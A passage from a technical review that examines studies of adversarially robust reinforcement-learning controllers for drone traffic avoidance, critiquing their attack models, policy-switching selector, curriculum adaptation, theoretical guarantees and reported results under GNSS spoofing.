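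Attacks have also become stronger since the early smoothing methods were developed, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that those methods did not withstand them well enough. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead alternates between training the policy and training an attacker that alters its observations, much as action-robust training does with an adversary that alters commands.

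### The case for transfer

Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their training alters actions, not observations. They argue that it also helps against altered observations because the resulting agents tend to have "more conservative and stable policies" that withstand shifts in their inputs.

The claim about conservatism is plausible, because an agent trained against interference may learn to pass other traffic at a greater distance, as in the earlier example of the wider path. If the policy adds 20 m of clearance, the drone can tolerate a position error that brings it 15 m closer, whether or not the coverage condition holds. The benefit depends on how much clearance the policy adds and whether the extra clearance is on the side where the error occurs.

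The claim about stability is harder to support, because action-robust training can make a policy more sensitive to position. In the earlier one-step example with $\alpha=0.2$, the agent commanded 0.625 to bring the executed action to 0.5. If the target action varies with position, the agent has to overcorrect everywhere, so its command changes 1.25 times as fast as the target. Once the adversary is gone, a given position error shifts the executed action 25% more than it would if the policy commanded the target itself. With $\alpha=0.4$, the increase is 67%. The drone's task is more complicated, but nothing in the NR-MDP objective rules out the same effect.

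Tessler and colleagues claim less for the method, acknowledging that it cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

### What the critic's sensitivity can show

Panda and colleagues also measured how sharply the critics of the two kinds of controller respond to changes in their inputs. This tested their theory's assumption that the critic's estimate changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between two observations. They collected states and actions from flights, rescaled them so that quantities in different units counted equally, and compared each sample with a neighbouring one. They also calculated the critic's gradient with respect to the state and reported its 95th percentile.

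| Controller | Attack budget $\varepsilon$ | Estimated critic sensitivity | 95th percentile of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 0 | 0.515 | 1.097 |
| Plain DDPG | 0.25 | 0.437 | 0.995 |
| Action-robust DDPG | 0 | 6.047 | 8.069 |
| Action-robust DDPG | 0.25 | 5.584 | 8.402 |

Without an attack, the action-robust critic was almost 12 times as sensitive as the plain one. This is evidence against any claim that action-robust training produces a smoother critic, which matters because Panda and colleagues start further training from that critic. The reward's sensitivity differed much less, at 0.505 against 0.414, so the gap comes mainly from the critics.

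It does not follow that the action-robust policy is 12 times as sensitive to false positions. Suppose the critic in the track example is

$$Q(x,a)=-c\,(a+0.02x)^2.$$

The best action is $-0.02x$ for any positive $c$, so raising $c$ from 1 to 12 makes the critic 12 times as sensitive without changing any command. A fair comparison would at least divide each critic's sensitivity by the spread of its estimates. The two policies may also visit different states, and if the researchers rescaled each policy's data separately, the same rescaled distance could represent different distances in metres.

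Zhang and colleagues identify a further problem with attacks that use a critic. The value of a false state $\hat s$ is the return the agent could expect if it were really there, but a spoofed aircraft is still at $s$. The loss therefore depends on $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, the value of taking the action chosen for $\hat s$ from the true state. Comparing a critic's estimates at neighbouring states does not measure this.

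The estimates are also not upper limits. If the gradients use the same units, at least 5% of samples have a local slope above the estimated sensitivity, for both controllers and at both attack budgets. The 0.25 budget is also small compared with the budgets of 2 to 5 that Panda and colleagues use in later training.

A more direct test would feed each policy the true and false positions from the same flights and measure how much its commands change. Checking the coverage condition at each step would show how often the training applies, and the result would not depend on the critic's scale.

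## Switching between several action-robust policies

The adversary share $\alpha$ determines which errors action-robust training covers, but an operator cannot know in advance how strong an attack will be. Panda and Guo therefore give the drone five policies to switch between during the flight. One is a plain DDPG policy ($\alpha = 0$), and the others are trained with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

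They treat the choice of policy as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler must use some plays to find out which machine pays best, and wants to use the rest on that machine. Here each policy is a machine, and a selector picks one at every time step. Each pick counts as a success or a failure, and success is more likely for policies whose value estimates change little under attack.

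### Generating the false observations

To see how the estimates change, Panda and Guo create false observations with the Frank-Wolfe attack. They first rescale every input by its mean and standard deviation, so a budget $\varepsilon$ of 2.5 lets the attack shift each input by up to 2.5 standard deviations. This is a large change, because if an input were normally distributed, only about 1% of its true values would lie that far from the mean.

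The attack starts from a random perturbation $\delta_0$ within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient $g_k$ of the policy's loss and moves part of the way towards the permitted perturbation that, to a first approximation, raises the loss most:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-F_k)\,\delta_k + F_k\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k), \qquad F_k = \frac{c}{k+c}.$$

The paper prints the weight as $c/k + c$, which is undefined at the first step ($k=0$), so the form above is probably the intended one.

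Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2, the current perturbation of one input is 0.5 and the weight is 0.4. The new perturbation is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.1$ if the gradient is positive, and −0.5 if it is negative. The attack needs no projection because a weighted average of two permitted values is also permitted.

The first weight is 1, so the first step moves every input to its limit. If the signs of the gradient never change after that, the attack produces the same perturbation as the one-step sign method, but if they do change, the perturbation moves inwards. Panda and Guo therefore describe the attack as more conservative than projected gradient descent.

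### Measuring the value shift

For each policy, Panda and Guo compare its own critic's estimates on false observations with a reference set, the plain critic's estimates for the plain policy on true observations. The shift is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets. For sets of equal size, this is the average gap between their values after sorting both. If the reference estimates are −10, −8 and −6 and the others are −12, −9 and −6, the gaps are 2, 1 and 0, so the shift is 1.

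A small shift is meant to indicate a robust policy, but the shift depends on differences between the critics as well as the effect of the attack. Action-robust critics learn while an adversary interferes, so their estimates differ from the plain critic's even on true data. Suppose the plain critic's average estimate is −10. One action-robust critic averages −12 on true data and −12.5 on false data, and another averages −10.5 on true data and −12 on false data. If the distributions differ only in their averages, the shifts are 2.5 and 2. The second policy looks more robust, although the attack lowered its average estimate by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the first.

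Sorting the estimates also discards which situation each one belongs to. Suppose a safe situation has a value of −2 and a dangerous one a value of −10. If false data make the safe one look dangerous and the dangerous one look safe, the critic's two estimates swap. The sorted lists are identical, so the measured shift is zero, even though the attack has caused a false alarm and hidden a conflict.

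It is also unclear whether all the policies faced equally strong attacks. Panda and Guo say the attack follows the gradient of the DDPG policy's loss. If they mean the plain policy, the false observations were designed to harm that policy, and the action-robust policies faced only an attack transferred from it.

### From shifts to choices

The selector needs a success probability for each policy. With $d_k$ as the shift of policy $k$ and $d_{\min}$ as the smallest of the five shifts, the probability is

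$$p_k = m\,\frac{d_{\min}}{d_k}.$$

Panda and Guo say that they set the multiplier $m$ to leave a 10% probability of choosing a policy other than the best. With $m=0.9$, invented shifts would give the following probabilities:

| Policy | Shift | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | 1.0 | 0.90 |
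| $\alpha=0.4$ | 1.8 | 0.50 |

The probabilities depend only on the ratios between the five shifts. They would be the same if every shift were a hundred times smaller, so they do not show whether the best policy is good enough.

The selector chooses a policy by discounted Thompson sampling. It counts the successes $S_k$ and failures $F_k$ of each policy $k$. At every step, it draws a number for each policy from a Beta distribution with parameters $S_k+a_0$ and $F_k+b_0$, where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are fixed starting values, and picks the policy with the highest number. A policy with many successes and few failures usually gets a high number, but the numbers for a policy with little evidence vary widely between 0 and 1, so the selector still tries it occasionally.

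After each pick, the selector multiplies all the counts by a discount, which Panda and Guo set to 0.8, and adds 1 to the chosen policy's successes or failures. The discount gives older results less weight, so the selector can switch to a different policy when the attack changes.

This example shows one update for two of the policies, with both starting values set to 1. The policy with $\alpha=0.2$ has 2 successes and 1 failure, and the policy with $\alpha=0.3$ has 1 success and 0.5 failures. On average, the draws would be 0.60 and 0.57, which slightly favours $\alpha=0.2$. This time, however, the draws are 0.55 and 0.68, so the selector picks $\alpha=0.3$, which succeeds.

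| Policy | Counts before ($S$, $F$) | Counts after ($S$, $F$) | Average draw before | Average draw after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 2, 1 | 1.6, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | 1, 0.5 | 1.8, 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

A single success reversed the preference. Uncertainty about the policy that the selector did not choose also increased, with the standard deviation of its draws rising from 0.20 to 0.21.

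Such quick reversals happen because the selector has a very short memory. With a discount of 0.8, the counts for all five policies together cannot total more than 5, and a result from 20 steps ago has only about 1% of its original weight. Panda and Guo train the selector for 800 steps at the first attack strength and then raise $\varepsilon$ in steps of 0.5, up to 2.5. If the later stages are of similar length, the counts at the end of training contain almost nothing from the weaker attacks.

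### The best share at each attack strength

The case for switching is that no single value of $\alpha$ is best at every $\varepsilon$. Panda and Guo found that the value shift grew roughly linearly with $\varepsilon$ for every policy. The policy with $\alpha=0.3$ generally had the smallest shift and so the highest success probability, but the policy with $\alpha=0.2$ did better at $\varepsilon=1.0$. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the gaps between the action-robust policies narrowed, but the policy with $\alpha=0.3$ stayed ahead.

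This is a rather weak case for switching. By Panda and Guo's measure, a drone that always used $\alpha=0.3$ would have the best policy at most of the attack strengths they tried. Switching would help mainly around $\varepsilon=1.0$, and only if the selector could recognize an attack of that strength. The ranking may also reflect differences between the critics rather than robustness, since Panda and Guo observed that the estimates for $\alpha=0.3$ were already close to the plain critic's.

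Alternating between policies that pass an obstacle on opposite sides carries the same risk as averaging them, since the drone could keep heading for the obstacle. The selector cannot prevent this because it chooses a policy using the success counts and does not take the drone's position into account.

### What the selector can measure in flight

Panda and Guo define the value shift by comparison with estimates for the true observation. A simulator has both the true and the false observation, but a spoofed drone has only the false one, so it cannot calculate the shift this way. If the drone had the true observation, it could act on that and would not need a robust policy.

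The published algorithm avoids the problem by using success probabilities computed in simulation. It decides each success by a random draw with one of these probabilities, so the result does not depend on how the drone flies. This removes most of the reason for using a bandit algorithm, which is to learn unknown odds from experience, because anyone who has computed the five probabilities for a given $\varepsilon$ can already see which is highest. The drone does not know $\varepsilon$ in flight, and it cannot learn $\varepsilon$ from random draws that use stored probabilities.

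Panda and Guo nevertheless argue that the selector can adapt to unfamiliar attacks by estimating the value shift online. The drone could, for example, compare the critics' recent values with values recorded on earlier flights with accurate data. The Wasserstein-1 distance compares whole distributions, so the two sets of values need not come from the same moments. But heavier traffic or an unusual route would also change the distribution, and the drone could mistake either for an attack.

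Using the reward as feedback would not solve the problem either. The drone would have to calculate the reward from reported positions, so if spoofing hid a conflict, the reward would not reflect the conflict. The selector would then record a success for a policy that had just flown the drone too close to an obstacle.

### Results under projected gradient descent

Panda and Guo tested the switching controller against a 50-step projected gradient descent attack, over 100 episodes with four moving obstacles. They assume the attacker eavesdrops on ADS-B broadcasts, uses them to train an imitation of the drone's policy, and computes the attack against the imitation.

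The comparison included plain DDPG, a PR-MDP controller, an NR-MDP controller trained without noise, and a DDPG controller trained on observations that the one-step sign method had altered with $\varepsilon=1.0$. Panda and Guo call this last method adversarial learning. They report that switching raised the average reward by 50%. They also report that it produced around 5% more conflict-free paths than adversarial learning and 10% more than probabilistic robust (PR-MDP) training.

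The gain in reward comes mainly from shorter routes. Since the reward consists largely of penalties, a 50% improvement may mean that the total penalty halved. Adversarial learning was nearly as safe as switching between policies, and its number of conflicts varied less. Panda and Guo conclude that adversarial learning achieves this safety through less efficient routes.

The differences in safety are small for a test of this size. If about 80% of paths were free of conflict, the difference between two controllers tested on 100 episodes each would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. A 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, and a 10-point gap would be suggestive but not conclusive. Averaging over several attack strengths, as Panda and Guo may have done, would make the figures more reliable.

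The adversarial-learning controller had trained at an $\varepsilon$ of 1.0, so it was also at a disadvantage against stronger attacks. The selector had trained on attacks up to 2.5, and Panda and Guo say that projected gradient descent produces shifts similar to those of the Frank-Wolfe attack. These results therefore show little about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

They also do not show whether switching caused the improvement. A fair test would compare the selector with the stored $\alpha=0.3$ policy used alone, but the comparison controllers did not include that policy. Panda and Guo did compare discounted Thompson sampling with three other selection methods: Thompson sampling without a discount, a method that usually picks the policy that currently looks best but sometimes picks at random, and a method that favours policies with uncertain results. Overall rewards did not differ significantly.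 The discounted version produced more conflict-free paths at $\varepsilon=2.0$ and $\varepsilon=2.5$, but by Panda and Guo's measure the same policy is best at both strengths, so tracking changes in the best policy is unlikely to explain the advantage.

Switching between policies may help the drone resist the attack. An attacker who imitates one policy and computes false observations against it can't be sure that they will also harm the others. A more capable attacker could imitate all five and look for false observations that harm most of them.

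### The test with a position bias

In a separate test, Panda and Guo falsified the drone's own position, as a spoofer might do to lengthen its route or hijack it. At every step, they added a random bias between 0.04 and 0.06 units. Because this bias is always positive and varies little, it acts almost like a constant offset of 0.05 units.

The switching controller earned higher rewards than the others and stayed close to its intended path. The PR-MDP and NR-MDP controllers did notably worse. Panda and Guo attribute the difference to those controllers' fixed countermeasures, which overcompensated for the bias.

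However, the bias is tiny compared with the distances that matter. The simulation's protective radius is 1.5 units, so 0.06 units is 4% of it. If that radius stood for the 100 m that defines an NMAC in the multi-aircraft studies, each coordinate would be wrong by about 3 to 4 m, whereas Zongo and colleagues allowed errors of up to 60 m. Panda and Guo class satellite spoofing as an attack that shifts observations by a large amount, but their test shifts them only slightly.

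An error this small should hardly affect any reasonable controller, so the large differences in reward may have existed without it. Testing the same controllers with accurate positions would show whether the differences remain. Panda and Guo also report only rewards for this test, not conflicts.

### The claim of antifragility

Panda and Guo call their controller antifragile, Nassim Taleb's term for things that benefit from disruption instead of just surviving it. They define a system as antifragile if its expected reward improves over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks, because it uses the variation to make better choices. This is less demanding than the usual meaning, since a controller whose reward drops from 100 to 40 when an attack begins and then recovers to 60 could qualify even though the attack left it worse off.

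The argument begins with an assumption about rewards. With $R_0$ as the plain policy's expected reward on true observations, $R_k$ as policy $k$'s expected reward under attack and $L$ as a constant, the assumption is

$$|R_k - R_0| \le L\,d_k.$$

Panda and Guo conclude from this that the policy with the smallest shift is best. The inequality only limits how far a policy's reward can be from $R_0$; the reward could be above or below $R_0$, and at any distance within that limit. Suppose $R_0$ is 10 and $L$ is 1. A policy with a shift of 2 may earn 8 while one with a shift of 3 earns 10, so choosing the smallest shift can mean choosing the worse policy. The assumption is also doubtful. In the earlier example where two estimates swap places, the shift is zero, so the assumption implies that the attack cannot change the reward.

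Their first theorem states that, while the attack stays constant, the probability of choosing the policy with the smallest shift approaches 1. However, the printed bound on the chance of a wrong choice does not depend on time, so it does not shrink as the flight goes on. With a fixed discount of 0.8, the chance itself cannot shrink to zero either. Even in the most favourable case, the best policy has 5 successes and no failures, and the other four have no recent results. With starting values of 1, the best policy then draws the highest number, and so is chosen, at only 60% of such steps.

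The theory also relies on a limit on regret, the total reward lost by not always using the best policy. Panda and Guo cite earlier work for a limit that grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero. Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023) wrote in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that discounted Thompson sampling still lacked such an analysis. They supplied one for a version that uses normal distributions, whereas Panda and Guo use Beta distributions. With a fixed discount of 0.8, the selector would keep making wrong choices at a roughly steady rate, so the average loss would not approach zero.

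In their second theorem, Panda and Guo claim that the expected reward keeps rising under an unfamiliar attack. Their proof starts from the inequality implied by the assumption: the reward under attack is at least $R_0 - L\,d$, where $d$ is the shift of the chosen policy. They differentiate both sides and argue that because $d$ falls as the selector improves, the reward must rise. This does not follow, because a quantity can fall while its lower bound rises. For example, if $R_0$ is 10 and $L\,d$ falls from 4 to 2, the lower bound rises from 6 to 8, but the reward could still drop from 9.5 to 8.5.

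The theorem's conclusion is also impossible as stated. If the reward's rate of increase stayed above zero as time goes to infinity, as the theorem claims, the reward would eventually pass any limit, but the drone's reward is bounded. Once the selector settles on the policy with the smallest shift, $d$ stops falling, so even the lower limit no longer rises. An appendix to the paper repeats the proof with the same step uncorrected.

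Panda and Guo's own measurements suggest that controllers do not gain from being attacked. The value shift grew with $\varepsilon$ for every policy, so the reward that the theory guarantees falls as attacks get stronger. Their tests compare different controllers under attack, so they cannot show whether any one controller gains from the attack.

A selector with reliable feedback could still help the drone recover part of its lost performance by switching from a poor policy to a better one after an attack begins. In Panda and Guo's analysis, the selector can at any moment perform at most as well as the best stored policy. A selector that also considered the drone's situation, which theirs does not, might do better than any single policy, for instance by using a cautious policy near obstacles and an efficient one elsewhere. If all five policies respond badly to a large, lasting bias, switching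 between them does not help, and the drone needs a policy with further training.

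## Adapting the policy to stronger attacks in stages

Panda and colleagues train an action-robust policy with a curriculum, a sequence of stages in which the false observations become more extreme. They train the policy only against gradient attacks, then test it against spoofing to find out whether training on one kind of false data helps against another.

### Choosing the starting point

The curriculum starts from the policy trained with $\alpha=0.1$. Panda and colleagues chose it using a measure they call catastrophic forgetting, a term that normally describes a network losing an old skill while it learns a new one. Here it means the Wasserstein-1 distance between the temporal-difference (TD) errors of plain DDPG and those of a policy $\pi$ under an attack with budget $\varepsilon$:

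$$f_\pi^{\varepsilon}=W_1\big(\mathrm{TD}_{\text{DDPG}},\,\mathrm{TD}_\pi^{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The distance grew as $\varepsilon$ increased from 1 to 5. It was smallest for the policy with $\alpha=0.1$ and largest for plain DDPG, although the policy with $\alpha=0.4$ came close to plain DDPG above $\varepsilon=3$. The curriculum begins below $\varepsilon=2$ because the distances there were still small. A small distance means that the critic's errors under attack resemble the plain critic's errors, but the drone may still fly badly under attack.

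The largest budget, 5, is twice the largest used in the policy-switching study. Even at $\varepsilon=4$, an attack can shift every input by up to four standard deviations.

### What happens in one stage

Each stage repeats the first four steps below until it has run a set number of episodes, then finishes with the fifth.

1. The drone flies with false observations from a ten-step projected gradient descent attack at the current $\varepsilon$, and a replay buffer stores the experiences.
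2. The algorithm draws 128 of these experiences and calculates the critic's TD errors for them. It also draws 128 reference errors, which it saved from the previous stage.
3. It adjusts the critic to reduce the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of errors.
4. It uses the adjusted critic to update the agent and the adversary, which still shares control of the action.
5. At the end of the stage, the critic's new errors become the reference for the next one, and $\varepsilon$ rises by 0.25.

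Going from 2.0 to 5.0 takes 13 stages. Panda and colleagues use the policy from the ninth, at $\varepsilon=4.0$, in their tests.

The training attacks are often milder than $\varepsilon$ allows. Each attack starts from a random shift between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, then moves every input by a tenth of $\varepsilon$ at each step. With $\varepsilon=4$, an input that starts with a shift of −2 and always moves upwards ends at 2 after ten steps, only half the permitted shift. If the direction never changes, about half of the inputs reach the limit.

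### Matching one set of errors to another

*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* gives the general rule for the distance between two distributions of single numbers. In the 2026 paper's form, with $q_\mu(u)$ as the value below which a share $u$ of the distribution $\mu$ lies, it is

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big|q_\mu(u)-q_\nu(u)\big|\,du.$$

For two samples of equal size, this is again the average gap after sorting. Suppose the reference errors are 0.3, −1.0, 0.9 and −0.2, and the current ones are 0.5, −2.0, 1.4 and −0.1:

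| Rank | Reference error | Current error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The distance is 0.45. To reduce it, training moves each current error towards the reference error of the same rank.

Ordinary DDPG instead trains the critic by Bellman regression, which pushes every TD error toward zero. The adaptation loss has no such term. In the example, the adaptation step moves three of the errors closer to zero but moves the fourth from −0.1 to −0.2, making the critic less accurate there. If the reference critic was badly wrong under attack, the adapted critic learns to make errors of similar size.

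The critic can still learn something about the attack, because each TD error includes the reward. If false data reduced the drone's reward by 1 per step, all the TD errors would fall by 1, and the critic would have to lower its value estimates to match the old errors. But as with the value shift, sorting the errors discards which situation produced each one, so a critic that overrates dangerous situations and underrates safe ones can match the reference just as well as one that does the opposite.

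The printed algorithm appears to make this worse by squaring each TD error and dividing it by a variance. Squaring removes the sign, so overrating a situation by 2 gives the same value as underrating it by 2. In traffic avoidance, overrating a dangerous situation is usually the worse mistake. The TD error keeps its sign elsewhere in the paper, so it is unclear which version the code uses.

### The transfer guarantee

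Panda and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why training on gradient attacks should help against spoofing. If an unseen attack produces TD errors similar to those in the last stage of training, they argue, the policy's return should also be similar. Let $\pi_K$ be the final policy, $\varepsilon_K$ the last budget and $\mathfrak{A}$ the unseen attack. The central inequality is

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi_K)\mid\mathfrak{A}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi_K)\mid\varepsilon_K\big]\Big|\le C\,\delta_{\mathfrak{A}},\qquad \delta_{\mathfrak{A}}=W_1\big(\mathrm{TD}^{\mathfrak{A}},\mathrm{TD}^{\varepsilon_K}\big).$$

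The full guarantee adds one term for the error in estimating the return from a limited number of flights and another for how flexible the policy network is.

To use the guarantee, an operator must know $\delta_{\mathfrak{A}}$, the distance between the TD errors under the new attack and those from the last stage. Measuring it requires TD errors from flights under the new attack, calculated with the true rewards. A spoofed drone in flight does not have these rewards, and anyone who can simulate the attack well enough to collect the errors can also measure the return directly. Panda and colleagues give no value of $\delta_{\mathfrak{A}}$ for either of their spoofing attacks, so even if the guarantee is correct, we don't know what it implies for their own tests.

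The constant $C$ is probably large. For a flight of $T$ steps, the sums in the proof simplify to

$$C=(L_r+\gamma L_Q)\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L_r$ and $L_Q$ limit how sharply the reward and the critic respond to their inputs. With 500 steps, the discount of 0.99 from *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, and the sensitivities of about 0.5 and 6 that Panda and colleagues estimated for the action-robust controller, $C$ is about 640. A TD-error distance of only 0.1 would then allow the return to change by 64. In one of their spoofing tests, the adapted policy's average total reward was −60.

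A related inequality bounds the change in return over the whole curriculum by a constant times the sum of the distances between consecutive stages. The curriculum raises $\varepsilon$ from 2.0 to 4.0 in eight increases, so if each distance were 0.1, the sum would be 0.8. Smaller increases tighten the bound only if the distance per stage shrinks faster than the number of stages grows.

### A reversed step in the proof

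The proof assumes that similar TD errors imply similar next states. It relies on a supposed general property of the Wasserstein distance, but the standard result runs the other way. *How Smooth Is Attention?* states it in a 2023 analysis, and *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* gives the same inequality: if a function $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, then

$$W_1(g_{\#}\mu,\,g_{\#}\nu)\le L\,W_1(\mu,\nu),$$

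where $g_{\#}\mu$ is the distribution of $g$'s outputs when its inputs follow $\mu$. Similar next states therefore lead to similar TD errors, but similar TD errors can come from very different next states. For example, one attack might make the drone pass 2 units to the left of an obstacle and another 2 units to the right. If the rewards and the critic's estimates are the same on both sides, the TD errors are identical, although the positions are 4 units apart.

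Another step is the claim that two false observations cannot be farther apart than the distributions of states that follow them. A robust policy would break this rule. For example, if it gives the same command whether an obstacle appears 200 m or 210 m away, the drone's true next position is the same in both cases, although the observations differ by 10 m.

TD errors can still reveal something about the return, by a simpler argument. If $o_0$ and $a_0$ are the first observation and action, adding up the discounted TD errors over a complete flight gives

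$$G_0=Q(o_0,a_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{TD}_t.$$

If the critic's estimate at take-off is −50 and the discounted errors add up to −30, the return is −80. Two attacks with the same take-off estimate therefore give the same average return if their discounted errors have the same average sum. With $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of 0.1 in the average error at every step would change the average return by at most 10.

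This argument holds only if the errors are signed, the rewards are the true ones, and the critic's estimate for the next state at one step is also its estimate for the current state at the following step. The printed algorithm evaluates the critic on a false observation for the current step but apparently on an unattacked one for the next step, so the terms do not cancel. A corrected calculation could be a useful diagnostic in simulation, but it would still require data from the attack in question.

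### Mission success under a constant bias

The adapted policy completed 99 to 100% of missions under a constant bias, compared with 20 to 24% for the best existing robust method. The abstract gives a range of 20 to 56% for the standard and robust controllers together, so the 56% must belong to plain DDPG. With 100 flights at each traffic density, the choice of flights can't explain differences this large. A controller that completes all 100 probably has a true success rate above 96% under the same conditions.

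Success only means arriving within 500 steps, so the result is strong evidence that the adapted policy can still reach its destination, but not that it avoids traffic.

An earlier version of the paper gives average rewards for a test with eight moving obstacles. The methods compared included Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty and a meta-learning method, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to different attack strengths.

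| Controller | Gradient attack, $\varepsilon=4$ | Gradient attack, $\varepsilon=5$ | Bias of 0.05 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | −52.9 | −50.6 | −71.2 |
| NR-MDP | −89.0 | −73.2 | −307.1 |
| PR-MDP | −74.3 | −72.5 | −248.0 |
| Smoothness penalty | −55.7 | −54.4 | −363.1 |
| Meta-learning | −59.0 | −59.9 | −327.8 |
| Curriculum adaptation | −49.4 | −47.8 | −60.1 |

Plain DDPG outperformed every existing robust method in all three tests. Under the gradient attacks, it scored about 3 points below the curriculum-adapted policy, a gap less than a third of the typical variation between flights. Under the position bias, the gap was 11 points, a clearer advantage for the curriculum but still small compared with the other methods' losses.

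Most controllers also scored slightly better at $\varepsilon=5$ than at $\varepsilon=4$, which contradicts the theory's assumption that a stronger attack lowers the reward. An attack that follows the gradient of the policy's loss may not find the observation that harms the flight most, especially when the shift is this large.

The losses under the position bias are surprisingly large for an error of 0.05 units, a tenth of the 0.5-unit distance at which the drone counts as having arrived. The way the simulator applies the bias may explain them. Panda and colleagues write that they add it to the drone's position at every time step. If they add it to the true position each time, the error stays at 0.05 units. If the simulator instead carries the shifted position forward, the bias pushes the drone another 0.05 units at every step, and the total shift would exceed the 12.8-unit route after about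 257 steps. Many of the drones would then run out of time.

The robust methods may also have had unsuitable settings. Panda and colleagues trained a policy with a smoothness penalty and set its budget to four standard deviations, which penalises any difference between the policy's actions across almost the whole range of normal observations. A policy that fully minimised this penalty would hardly react to traffic or to its destination. A smaller budget would be fairer for a test with a small bias. Panda and colleagues also give two figures for the length of this policy's training, 40 episodes and 100.

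The results may also depend on the training run. Panda and colleagues list testing policies trained from independent seeds as future work, so the comparison may rest on one trained policy per method. Flying each policy 100 times measures how its results vary between flights, but not between training runs. The robust methods' low scores are therefore weak evidence that robust training generally makes a drone worse at coping with a position bias.

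### Obstacle-luring drift

When the drift made the nearest obstacle seem farther away, the adapted policy earned the highest rewards at every traffic density. It also reached its destination in fewer steps, with the median falling by up to about 22%. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 45%, but that figure probably comes from a different comparison or a different average, so it should not be used to describe a typical flight.

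A shorter flight may mean that the policy found a better route or made a smaller detour around an obstacle. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how close the drone actually came to the obstacle. Panda and colleagues instead give the difference between the reported and true clearances, described earlier, and take the adapted policy's results as a sign of accurate risk assessment.

The attack creates the error in the data, so the difference does not measure how well the policy assesses risk. The policy can affect the difference only by changing the aircraft's path. For instance, if the aircraft stays away from the obstacle, the attack may never reach full strength. The difference can be small on a safe flight, but also when the aircraft passes dangerously close to the obstacle and the data are accurate.

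Panda and colleagues also compare individual flights. After the attack began, the adapted policy kept a smoother altitude and a more stable clearance, though a stable clearance can still be too small. They do not report the average true clearance over the 100 flights, so it is unknown whether the adaptation increased it.

### How large is 8 m?

The largest bias in this test is 8 m, but the simulator gives the route, the obstacles and the arrival distance in unnamed units. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* describes a closely related simulator with a safety margin of 0.4 m around an obstacle, where Panda and colleagues write 0.4 units. This suggests that one unit is a metre, but the resulting distances are strange. The whole route would be only 12.8 m long, so the largest bias would be more than 60% of its length. The constant bias of 0.05 units would be 5 cm, far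 less than the ordinary error of a satellite receiver.

If the two tests were meant to use biases of similar size, 0.05 units would be 8 m, so one unit would be 160 m. The route would then be about 2 km long and the protective radius 240 m, which is more realistic for a drone.

The choice changes how hard the test is. Suppose the drone is 3 units from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1.5 units, and the planner's $\rho$ is 1. With accurate data, the planner removes 25% of the drone's speed towards the obstacle.

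| Length of one unit | Distance in the drone's data | Approach speed that the planner removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 11 units | 1.9% |
| 160 m | 3.05 units | 24.2% |

The attack almost disables the planner's avoidance at a scale of 1 m per unit but barely affects it at 160 m per unit. Without knowing the scale, nobody can tell whether the adapted policy withstood a severe attack or a mild one.

### Conflicts and the choice of the final policy

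The best evidence on safety comes from comparing policies from different points in the curriculum. Panda and colleagues tested the starting policy and the policies from $\varepsilon=3$, 4 and 5 against a constant bias of 0.05 units, over 100 episodes with eight moving obstacles. The starting policy had the most conflicts on average, and its number of conflicts varied most between flights. The three adapted policies had similar averages, and the one from $\varepsilon=4$ had the lowest median and the narrowest spread. The starting policy also earned lower and less consistent rewards.

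This is the clearest sign that action-robust training alone left the drone poorly protected against a false position and that further training helped. In the earlier version, the adapted policy also had fewer conflicts and completed more conflict-free flights than plain DDPG under both gradient attacks and a position bias. None of these conflict counts comes from the obstacle-luring attack, the one designed to hide conflicts.

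The same comparison weakens the claim that the spoofing attack was unseen. Panda and colleagues use the number of conflicts under a position bias to justify taking the policy from $\varepsilon=4$. The attack therefore helped determine which network they presented, although it did not affect the networks' weights. The effect on the averages is probably small, since the three candidates performed similarly. A stricter test would choose the policy using gradient attacks alone and use spoofing only for the final evaluation.

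Panda and colleagues also compared step sizes for the curriculum. Policies trained with increases of 0.25 earned higher and steadier rewards under the position bias than those trained with increases of 1.0 or 2.0. Panda and colleagues argue that large increases make the policy too conservative because the critic has to match very different sets of errors. But smaller increases also mean more stages. From $\varepsilon=2$ to $\varepsilon=4$, increases of 0.25 give nine stages, compared with three for 1.0 and two for 2.0. If every stage has the same number of episodes, the policy with the smallest steps trains for three to four and a half times as many episodes, which could explain its advantage.

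Longer training could also explain part of the improvement over the starting policy. To separate the causes, one could train one copy of the starting policy for the same number of extra episodes with accurate data, and another on the same false observations with ordinary Bellman regression. If the second copy avoided conflicts as well as the adapted policy did, the benefit would come from practice with false observations, and matching the TD errors would be unnecessary.

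## Training many aircraft on falsified traffic pictures

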